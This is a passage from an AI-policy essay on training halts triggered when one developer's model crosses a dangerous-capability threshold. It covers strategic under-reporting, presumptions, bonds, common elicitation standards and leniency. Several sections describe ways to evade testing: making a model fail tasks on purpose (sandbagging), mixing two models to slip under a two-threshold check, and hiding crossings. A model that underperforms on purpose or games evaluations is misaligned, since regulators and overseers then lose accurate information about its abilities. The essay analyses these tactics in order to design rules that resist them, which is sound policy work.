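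A small change in the inputs can change the regulator's decision. Suppose B gives the regulator a misleading account of its compute and a deliberately worsened loss figure, and the regulator lowers its starting estimate from 60% to 30%. B also reports "below". Even a regulator that assumes strategic reporting would then put the chance at 24/90.5, or about 27%. That is under the one-in-three line, so B would keep training. With an accurate starting estimate, the same false report would have left the chance at 56%. Distrust of B's test results therefore makes inference more necessary but also less reliable, because it gives B a reason to distort the inputs.

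*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require developers to report their capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. It warns that without these reports, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Hardware is probably the easiest of the three to confirm, since officials could check suppliers' records.

How a company uses its chips is harder to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log the computing time and purpose of each job it runs, so that outsiders can see how much computing goes to improving capabilities. They concede that their basic method would not work against companies determined to cheat, but argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size in B's compute would hardly change an estimate of its capability,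 whereas an undisclosed training method could change it a great deal.

### How developers would respond

If the regulator ignores B's reports and halts B whenever the inference from A puts the chance that B has also crossed above one in three, B gains nothing by understating its score, because D in the earlier inequality is zero.

This would probably make the developers report their results more honestly, but it would also give them less reason to test. B gains nothing by testing thoroughly, because a low score would not release it from the halt and a high one would embarrass it. The same is true of C if the inference extends to it.

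Once reports are honest again, the chance that B has crossed the threshold despite reporting "below" is 14%, rather than 56%, so the regulator would be tempted to let B continue. But if developers expect the regulator to do that, they have a reason to understate again, and the reports stop being informative. To prevent this, the regulator would have to commit to a policy in advance and keep to it even when a report looked believable.

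B would meanwhile put its effort into whatever still affects the decision. If inference is the only ground for the halt, B can avoid the halt by changing the inputs or overturning the inference. It has more reason to make its training look small and its methods look different, keep its loss figure high, and argue that A's testers made a mistake. It would also gain more from spending on expert witnesses than on testers.

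The change also affects whether A's crossing is reported at all. Nobody can infer anything from a crossing until someone reports it, and the first report now stops several companies. Under a lineage-specific halt, B and C would want A stopped. If they found a dangerous ability by testing A's public model, or heard about a hidden result from one of A's former employees, they would have good reason to tell the regulator. If A's crossing would stop them too, they would do better to keep quiet.

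Suppose this cuts the chance that someone exposes A from 40% to 20%, and the fine is $1.5 billion. The expected cost of hiding the crossing falls from $600 million to $300 million. The gain from hiding it also falls, because a halt hurts A less when its rivals stop as well. If that gain drops from $500 million to $400 million, hiding the crossing goes from an expected loss of $100 million to an expected gain of $100 million.

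These figures could be reversed for a developer with a long lead, which might welcome a general freeze. But the three leading companies are so close together that a freeze would preserve very little advantage for any of them. If the June order against Anthropic had also been likely to stop Amazon's own models, Amazon's chief executive would have had a strong reason not to tell officials about the jailbreak.

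Inference may therefore help the regulator most when it least needs a company's cooperation, such as when an accident or an outside test reveals the first crossing. If the regulator relies on A to report its own crossing, a firm policy of extending every halt to A's rivals could mean that the regulator never hears about it.

### When a regulator hardly needs inference

If an independent team can test every developer's best model, the regulator can largely ignore what the developers report. Suppose the team misses 5% of the models above the threshold and correctly clears 95% of those below. If a model initially has a 60% chance of being above the threshold, a verdict of "below" reduces that chance to 3/41, or about 7%. Inference from one developer's crossing still matters a little among very close rivals, because if the initial chance is 90%, the same verdict reduces it only to about 32%.

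Testers may be able to reach a 5% miss rate for hacking, but probably not for harm that an AI system might cause by acting on its own, since they can't be sure they have thought of every route it might take. A regulator would need to keep comparing companies for that kind of threshold, however good its access.

If B has published its last model's weights, the regulator can also test that model without B's help. The halt would stop the successor that B is training, which outsiders can't test, but inferring the successor's capabilities from B's last model takes less extrapolation than inferring them from A's model. Knowing whether the successor belongs to the same family as the published model would help, and Charnock and colleagues include this among the facts that developers should disclose about internal models.

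A halt based on training size still requires inference from past models, because somebody has to choose the limit by estimating how much compute a dangerous model needs.

A compute limit can easily be set too high. By McCandlish's figures, a limit of 10^26 operations would have missed most of this year's Claude models, and he said that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 as the point at which rules for large developers should apply. He expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. The draft treaty's ban starts at 10^24, ten times lower than Anthropic's recommendation.

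Even a low limit would need regular revision. If training methods doubled in efficiency every year, a limit of 10^25 would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10^24 after three years to catch the same capabilities. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can also improve a model's performance by using more compute when it answers, which a limit on training does not count.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, raised a concern about what Anthropic's disclosure means for international agreements. Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, would make research public on the assumption that inspectors watch every computing cluster large enough to use it. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters that nobody watches may soon be large enough too. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had described "most" of this year's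 models, so the largest ones may well have used more than 10^26. That makes the problem less immediate, but the trend is in the same direction.

### Is an untested developer guilty?

One argument against halting B uses the same 100 developers. With strategic reporting, 86 of them report "below". If the regulator halts them all, it stops 38 companies that truthfully reported a model below the threshold. They have broken no rule, and no honest report would have prevented the halt. The regulator would be punishing them for A's test result and for a motive they share with the 48 that reported falsely. Tax officials don't assume that every return is false, even though most taxpayers would gain by understating their income.

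The evidence for widespread understatement is also thin. Nobody has run a scale-wide halt, so the 80% in the example is a guess about behaviour under a rule that doesn't exist. Companies' recent behaviour looks better than that. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with publishing its loss figures despite a real disadvantage to itself, and Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. McCandlish accepted a similar disadvantage when he disclosed Anthropic's compute. Another sign of better behaviour is that Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests for biological weapons.

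Stricter rules against evasion can also hurt honest companies. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study regulators who can see only how a system performs on tests. They show that if a provider can combine two failing systems into one that passes, no rule can keep out every provider that breaks a requirement and still admit every provider that meets it.

When a halt has two thresholds, a developer can hide a crossing by mixing two models. Suppose a developer crosses if its model solves at least 20 of 40 hacking tasks or at least 20 of 40 biology tasks. One of its models solves 30 hacking tasks and 6 biology tasks, and another does the reverse, so both have crossed. A service that sends each task to one of the two at random would solve about 18 of each kind and appear to be below both thresholds. The regulator could catch this trick by lowering the thresholds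 to 15, but that would also stop an honest developer whose single model solves 18 of each.

These are good reasons not to treat a suspicion as a finding, but weaker reasons to let B continue training. A halt is a precaution, so it needs less proof than a punishment such as a fine. Letting all 86 developers continue would spare the 38 with harmless models an unnecessary halt, but it would also let 48 dangerous models go forward. If a dangerous model is twice as bad as an unnecessary halt, letting everyone continue does 96 units of harm, while halting everyone does 38.

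The halt also doesn't have to rest on a suspicion that B is dishonest. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as that the tasks are a fair stand-in for the real danger and that the testers tried hard enough. Outside experts would review the list, and development would stop if the justification was inadequate. B would then have to support its report because it holds the evidence. Singh and colleagues observe that when the regulator has to prove a violation, providers have considerable room to evade the rules because of what only they know.

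But Barnett and Thiergart also think many of the assumptions can't be well justified at present. If their rule were applied strictly, it might stop every frontier developer, including C, however honest and careful they were. The charge of presumed guilt would then be fair, because it's unreasonable to ask a company to prove something that nobody knows how to prove.

Much depends on whether B can clear itself quickly. If the independent team from the earlier example tested all 86 developers, it would clear about 36 of the 38 harmless ones and wrongly clear only 2 or 3 of the 48 dangerous ones. For a developer that passed, the chance of being above the threshold would fall from 56% to about 6%. An honest company would lose a few weeks of training waiting for the test, which is reasonable if the danger is serious. If no tester were available and the halt lasted six months, the 38 honest companies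 would have a much stronger complaint.

Suspicion is also a weaker reason to stop a company that is far behind. If the regulator starts from a 15% chance that C's model is above the threshold and assumes that C reports as strategically as anyone, a report of "below" lowers that chance only to 13%. That is still well under one in three, so the regulator could distrust C's report almost completely and have no good reason to stop C.

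## Halt rules that make honest reporting pay

A regulator that can't rely on developers' reports still has to distinguish B, whose model probably matches A's, from C, whose model probably doesn't. This is easier if B loses by hiding its model's ability and C gains by showing its model's limits. Under the earlier inequality, a developer benefits from understating if G × D is greater than p × F + R, so a halt rule can discourage understating by lowering the gain from escaping the halt or raising the expected penalty for getting caught.

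### Presuming that everyone has crossed

Under a rebuttable presumption, once A's model crossed the threshold, the regulator would assume that B's and C's had too, until they showed otherwise. B would no longer benefit from reporting "below" without evidence, so D would be zero for any such report. C would have a reason to test thoroughly, which it lacks when the regulator ignores reports.

Economists have shown why such a rule might lead a company to tell the truth even if it would rather stay quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes of zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie on the label, but can leave it blank. Buyers should assume that a box with a blank label is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label says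 "at least six", they should assume the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore does best to give the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise concluded that buyers assume a salesman is withholding unfavourable information. Economists call this result unraveling.

The least capable developers would disclose first, because a weaker model means a shorter halt. Suppose C's model solves 6 of the 40 hacking tasks, a fourth company's model solves 18 and B's solves 27. The regulator halts each company for one week per task that it believes the company's model can solve. If all three say nothing, the regulator assumes the average and halts each of them for 17 weeks. C can cut its halt to 6 weeks by proving its score. The average for the two silent companies then rises to 22.5, so the fourth company, which was content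 with 17 weeks, now does better to prove its score of 18. Only B is still silent, and the regulator can guess, without testing B's model, that B is hiding a high score.

### Why silence may reveal little

Grossman's argument applies only to statements that are easy to make and check, such as a diamond's weight, and not to claims like a doctor's that he is the best in the world. The seller must also know the product's quality, and buyers must know that the seller knows it.

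AI capabilities fit these conditions badly. Grossman's seller can't claim apples that aren't in the box, but a developer facing a halt wants its model to look weak, and it can easily hide some of what the model can do. Any model can get a low score, so B can produce one as easily as C. The presumption works only if B has to satisfy a tester it doesn't control.

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that unraveling can also fail when the audience isn't sure the silent party knows anything. C might say nothing because it hasn't finished testing or can't find a qualified tester. Suppose 15 of 100 developers in C's position have models above the threshold, and half of the other 85 can't gather their evidence in time. About 57 developers stay silent, and only 26% of them have crossed the threshold. That is below the one-in-three line from the previous section, so the regulator would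 have no good reason to stop C for its silence. For developers in B's position, where 60 in 100 have crossed, the same calculation gives 75%.

The presumption therefore suits close rivals better than distant followers. The regulator could limit it to developers within a fixed distance of A on a public index, and set that distance before anyone crosses the threshold. It should also be careful about excusing developers that don't know what their models can do, because that would give B a reason not to test. One compromise is to offer C a tester and end its excuse a few weeks later.

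Some companies may stay quiet because they think their quality is obvious. Economists call this countersignaling. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a 2018 empirical study, reports evidence of it. C could make this mistake if everyone in the industry already thinks it is far behind.

Grossman also considered goods whose quality is too costly to check, such as how well a car is built. Buyers can still see whether the car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty, and buyers are suspicious of a seller that offers less than a full warranty. An AI developer could post a bond that it loses if anyone shows within a year that its model had the dangerous ability all along. Suppose the bond is $1.5 billion and a hidden ability has a one-in-three chance of being discovered. If B's model has crossed, the bond costs B $500 million on average, which cancels the gain in the first example. If C thinks there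 is a 2% chance that its tests missed the ability, the bond costs C about $10 million on average.

C may not have $1.5 billion to set aside. It could buy insurance instead, and an insurer would probably insist on testing the model before covering it.

### One standard of testing for everyone

A minimum elicitation standard would stop B from testing lightly and truthfully reporting a low score. The law might require 50 million tokens per task, several attempts at each task, and some further training to bring out hidden abilities. In the earlier example based on AISI's figures, a model crossed a two-hour threshold at roughly 16 million tokens. Under the standard, B would break a rule if it stopped at 10 million and reported "below", and its own logs would show the violation.

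Such a standard covers only the effort that officials can count, so B could meet it by spending all 50 million tokens on clumsy prompts. The figure would also go out of date, because newer models generally gain more from large budgets. A relative standard might last longer. For example, developers could be required to spend at least as much effort per task on dangerous-capability tests as on the benchmarks they advertise.

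Having outsiders do the elicitation with one common test is a stronger remedy, because B then makes none of the choices that could lower its score. Alaga and Schuett favoured a shared auditor that would apply the same tests, process and thresholds to every developer, which would also settle most disputes over whether results are comparable. They expected developers to hesitate, since a pause could cost them millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. Developers might agree only if they trusted the auditor, thought the tests were objective and saw their main competitors join. Several auditors would give developers more choice and might catch more kinds of failure, but they would struggle to agree on a common threshold.

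Developers can also train a model to do badly on a test they know well. Alaga and Schuett suggested keeping the questions and parts of the method secret, and using long tests that involve people at several stages.

Some evidence on secret tests comes from *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a market where six invented AI companies compete for 40 months, alongside an evaluator, a regulator, funders, a media outlet and 51 groups of customers. Language models made the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator in ten runs of each version, and simple fixed rules made them in another 50. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a company's benchmark score and how well its model served the customers who cared about the skills tested.

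When all 13 benchmarks changed from public to private, the gap shrank on ten and widened on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the runs with fixed rules, it shrank on nine. The private version of the clinical test gave more credit for general reasoning, which the companies had already developed, so their scores rose without any improvement in what medical customers received.

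These companies wanted to look strong, but B wants to look weak, so the numbers don't apply to a halt. The problem with the clinical test probably does apply. A secret hacking test that relied too much on general reasoning could make C look more dangerous than it is, and C couldn't inspect the questions to object.

The simulation offers little evidence about regulators' interventions. The regulator in every run could issue advisories, order audits and impose sanctions, but its audits never blocked a release. Dave and colleagues did not compare stronger with weaker regulation, and they left studies of disclosure rules and audits for future work. In a small side experiment, companies could pay the evaluator for extra attempts and early access to new benchmarks. In the two runs that used language models, the gap between scores and customers' experience widened by about 0.01 on a scale from 0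 to 1. Two runs are too few to establish an effect, though the result is consistent with the worry about auditors who depend on the companies they test.

A common test would also cost small developers a larger share of their sales. If full elicitation cost each company $5 million a year, B would spend 0.025% of its $20 billion in sales, while a developer with $100 million in sales would spend 5%. The government could avoid this by paying for the tests and charging developers according to how much computing they use.

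### When one rule can sort every developer correctly

Even with good tests, a regulator may have no rule that stops every developer above the threshold and clears every developer below it. The mixing trick from the previous section is one reason. Singh and colleagues also proved the converse, that a regulator that sees only test results can find such a rule if every random mixture of failing systems fails too and a technical condition about borderline cases holds.

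A single threshold on an average score meets the condition. If one model solves 22 of 40 hacking tasks and another solves 30, a service that switches between them at random will average between 22 and 30, so it still exceeds a threshold of 20. A checklist usually doesn't meet the condition, as the earlier example of mixing a hacking model and a biology model showed.

The regulator could close that loophole by adding the two scores, but that would change what the rule forbids. Each model in that mix solved 36 tasks in total, as would any mixture of them, so a limit of 36 on the total would catch them all. But a model that solved 25 hacking tasks and 2 biology tasks would total 27 and pass, although it is well over the hacking threshold. If the regulator can examine the models, it can test each one separately.

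The rules Singh and colleagues constructed work like bets. A provider pays a fee and earns money according to its test results, at odds that prevent a failing provider from profiting on average. For a hacking threshold of half the tasks, the regulator could multiply a developer's stake by 1.5 for each task its model fails and by 0.5 for each task it solves. A developer whose model solves exactly half the tasks would get its stake back on average. If C's model solves 10% of them, C's stake grows by an average factor of 1.4 per task, or about 29-fold over ten tasks, though the scheme would cap the winnings. If a model solves 75%, the stake shrinks on average to about 6% of its original value over ten tasks.

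In one experiment, two providers offered systems that identified birds in photographs. The systems were not allowed to rely on misleading clues, such as the water in the background of most waterbird pictures. The provider that met this requirement earned the maximum of 250 units on a fee of 15, and the other never recovered its fee. Providers carry the burden of proof here, as they do under the presumption, because they have to stake money on their own results.

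In a halt, however, B could win the bet by making its model fail every task. Over ten tasks its stake would grow about 58-fold, twice C's honest average. Singh and colleagues define a provider by the results its system produces, so their scheme can't distinguish a weak model from one that is sandbagging. A regulator that used it would still need outsiders to elicit the model's capabilities.

They also assumed that what happens to one provider doesn't depend on the others. A scale-wide halt breaks that assumption, since C could pass every test and still have to stop because of A's result. Their theory applies much better to a rule that lets developers clear themselves individually than to one that stops everyone over a single developer's result.

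### Leniency for a developer that reports itself

Someone has to report the first crossing before B or C has anything to disprove. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed how the law should treat people who report their own harmful acts, as companies sometimes do under environmental and safety rules. They found that self-reporting saves the authorities the cost of detecting those who come forward, and that those people benefit from facing a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

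Suppose a company that hides a violation has a one-in-three chance of paying a $1.5 billion penalty, an expected cost of $500 million. If the government offers a $490 million penalty to any company that confesses, confessing becomes slightly cheaper than hiding. This hardly weakens the deterrent, and the government doesn't have to find the violation itself.

A crossing isn't an offence, though, so A may owe no fine that the government could reduce. A loses training time by reporting. In the previous section's example, a scale-wide halt cost A $400 million, and A came out $100 million ahead by keeping quiet. Leniency would have to be worth more than $100 million to A to make reporting the better choice.

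Letting A resume two months before its rivals would be enough to make honest reporting pay. If a six-month halt costs A about $67 million a month, the early restart would save it about $133 million. But A is the only company known to have a dangerous model, so it should not be the first to resume.

A payment would avoid this problem. All the large developers could contribute to a fund that pays $150 million to the first to report a crossing. The payment should stay below the $400 million that A loses in the halt, or developers could profit from building a dangerous model. Even a modest payment would be hard to defend politically, because the public would see a company collecting money for creating a hazard.

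Leniency can more easily cover the mistakes that a crossing reveals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours modelled on rules that can reduce penalties or grant immunity for organisations that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it. Suppose A learns in December that it tested its model badly in October and wrongly reported "below". To report the crossing, A must also admit that its earlier report was wrong, and without a safe harbour it could be penalised for that mistake.

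These protections reasonably exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases, but that leaves a company that has already hidden a result for two months with no reason to come forward. A fine that grows with each week of delay would give it a reason to report.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that systems for reporting harmful events may work better when the people reporting share an interest in doing so, or when safe harbours or other incentives encourage them. A scale-wide halt instead gives developers a shared interest in staying silent. The report also suggests that a system could require reports from developers and accept voluntary ones from the businesses and people who use their models. Customers might then tell a regulator about an ability in A's model that B and C had noticed but not reported.

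### Penalties that match the gain

The fine needed to deter B rises as the chance of exposure falls. For a $500 million gain, the break-even fine is $1.5 billion if the chance is one in three, as assumed earlier, and $5 billion if it is one in ten. Alaga and Schuett suggested tying the penalties in a pausing contract to revenue. Revenue-based penalties would be better than a fixed cap, but B's gain depends more on its position in the race than on its sales.

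A regulator could avoid estimating the gain in money by imposing a longer halt instead of a fine. Suppose B trained for 90 days when it should have stopped. If B had a one-in-three chance of being caught, a 270-day halt for B alone would set it back 90 days on average, roughly matching the gain. The regulator could also make B delete whatever it trained in those 90 days. Even this might be too lenient, because models now help to build their successors, so 90 days of progress today could be worth more than 270 days next year.

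Large fines would also punish honest mistakes. In the previous section, 6 of the 44 developers that honestly reported "below" were wrong. If a regulator caught a third of wrong reports and fined each one $1.5 billion, an honest "below" would cost a developer about $68 million on average. A developer might respond by testing harder, which would be good, or by refusing to give a verdict. Punishing developers for lying or falling short of the elicitation standard would be fairer than punishing them for being wrong. And a company with sales of $100 million can't pay $1.5 billion, so raising the fine beyond what would bankrupt it has no further effect.

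Stiffer penalties can reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as either the damages or the chance of being caught rises. One possible explanation is that buyers who can expect compensation have less to fear from a silent seller and will pay more. If a regulator wrongly assumed that a $5 billion fine had frightened B into honesty, it might treat B's silence as reassuring, which would make silence more valuable to B. The regulator should therefore keep the presumption however large the fine is.

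### A shorter halt for open records

A halt could last six months for developers that keep their records closed and six weeks for those that open their test logs, model lists and records of internal use. It could also be narrower for developers that open their records, letting them keep improving existing products while they stop new large training runs. This relief would have to depend on what the records show. Otherwise, B could open its records, reveal a crossing and still resume early. With that condition, if B has crossed and C has not, only C would gain much by opening its records.

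B could tidy its records after hearing that A had crossed, so the regulator could offer the shorter halt only to developers that had already given it standing access, for instance through embedded evaluators. Developers would then have to choose before they knew who would cross first, when opening their records would seem more like a precaution against a longer halt.

The main drawback is the risk to trade secrets. Suppose a halt would cost C $40 million, and C believes that opening its records could expose methods worth $100 million. C would keep its records closed even though its model is harmless, and the regulator couldn't tell C from B. C is more likely to do this if it has found a way to build good models with little computing, because its methods may then be its most valuable asset.

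Alaga and Schuett suggested letting auditors view a model's trained parameters in rooms cut off from outside networks. They also warned that auditors are unlikely to be as secure as the leading labs, so each auditor gives thieves another target. These are good reasons to have few auditors with strong security, although having fewer auditors would make it harder to get a second opinion.

### A weapon for leaders and laggards

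A company might want to trigger a halt even when its model isn't dangerous. Alaga and Schuett worried that leading developers could dishonestly trigger pauses to delay their competitors, and that lagging developers might trigger them to catch up. Some of the rules above would strengthen this incentive. If A expects to be $200 million better off with everyone frozen, a $150 million payment for reporting first raises its reward to $350 million. Under the presumption, B and C would then have to prove that their models lack an ability that A's may not have either.

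A could also shape the tests. Its engineers know the most about drawing out a model's abilities, so officials would probably ask them to help write the elicitation standard. A could then recommend a standard that suits its own models and that C can barely afford.

Alaga and Schuett proposed transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a crossing would probably take several teams. A regulator could go further by having an independent team reproduce A's result before extending the halt to B and C. A would stop as soon as it reported, and would have to show the independent team exactly how it got the result.

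This check would delay the halt for the other developers, perhaps by a week or two, and B's model might be just as dangerous in the meantime. If the regulator thinks that risk is too high, it could stop everyone at once and let B and C resume immediately if the team can't reproduce the result. A would then stay stopped until it had been halted for twice as long as B and C. It would lose this extra time even if the false alarm was an honest mistake, so it might hesitate to report a result it wasn't sure of.
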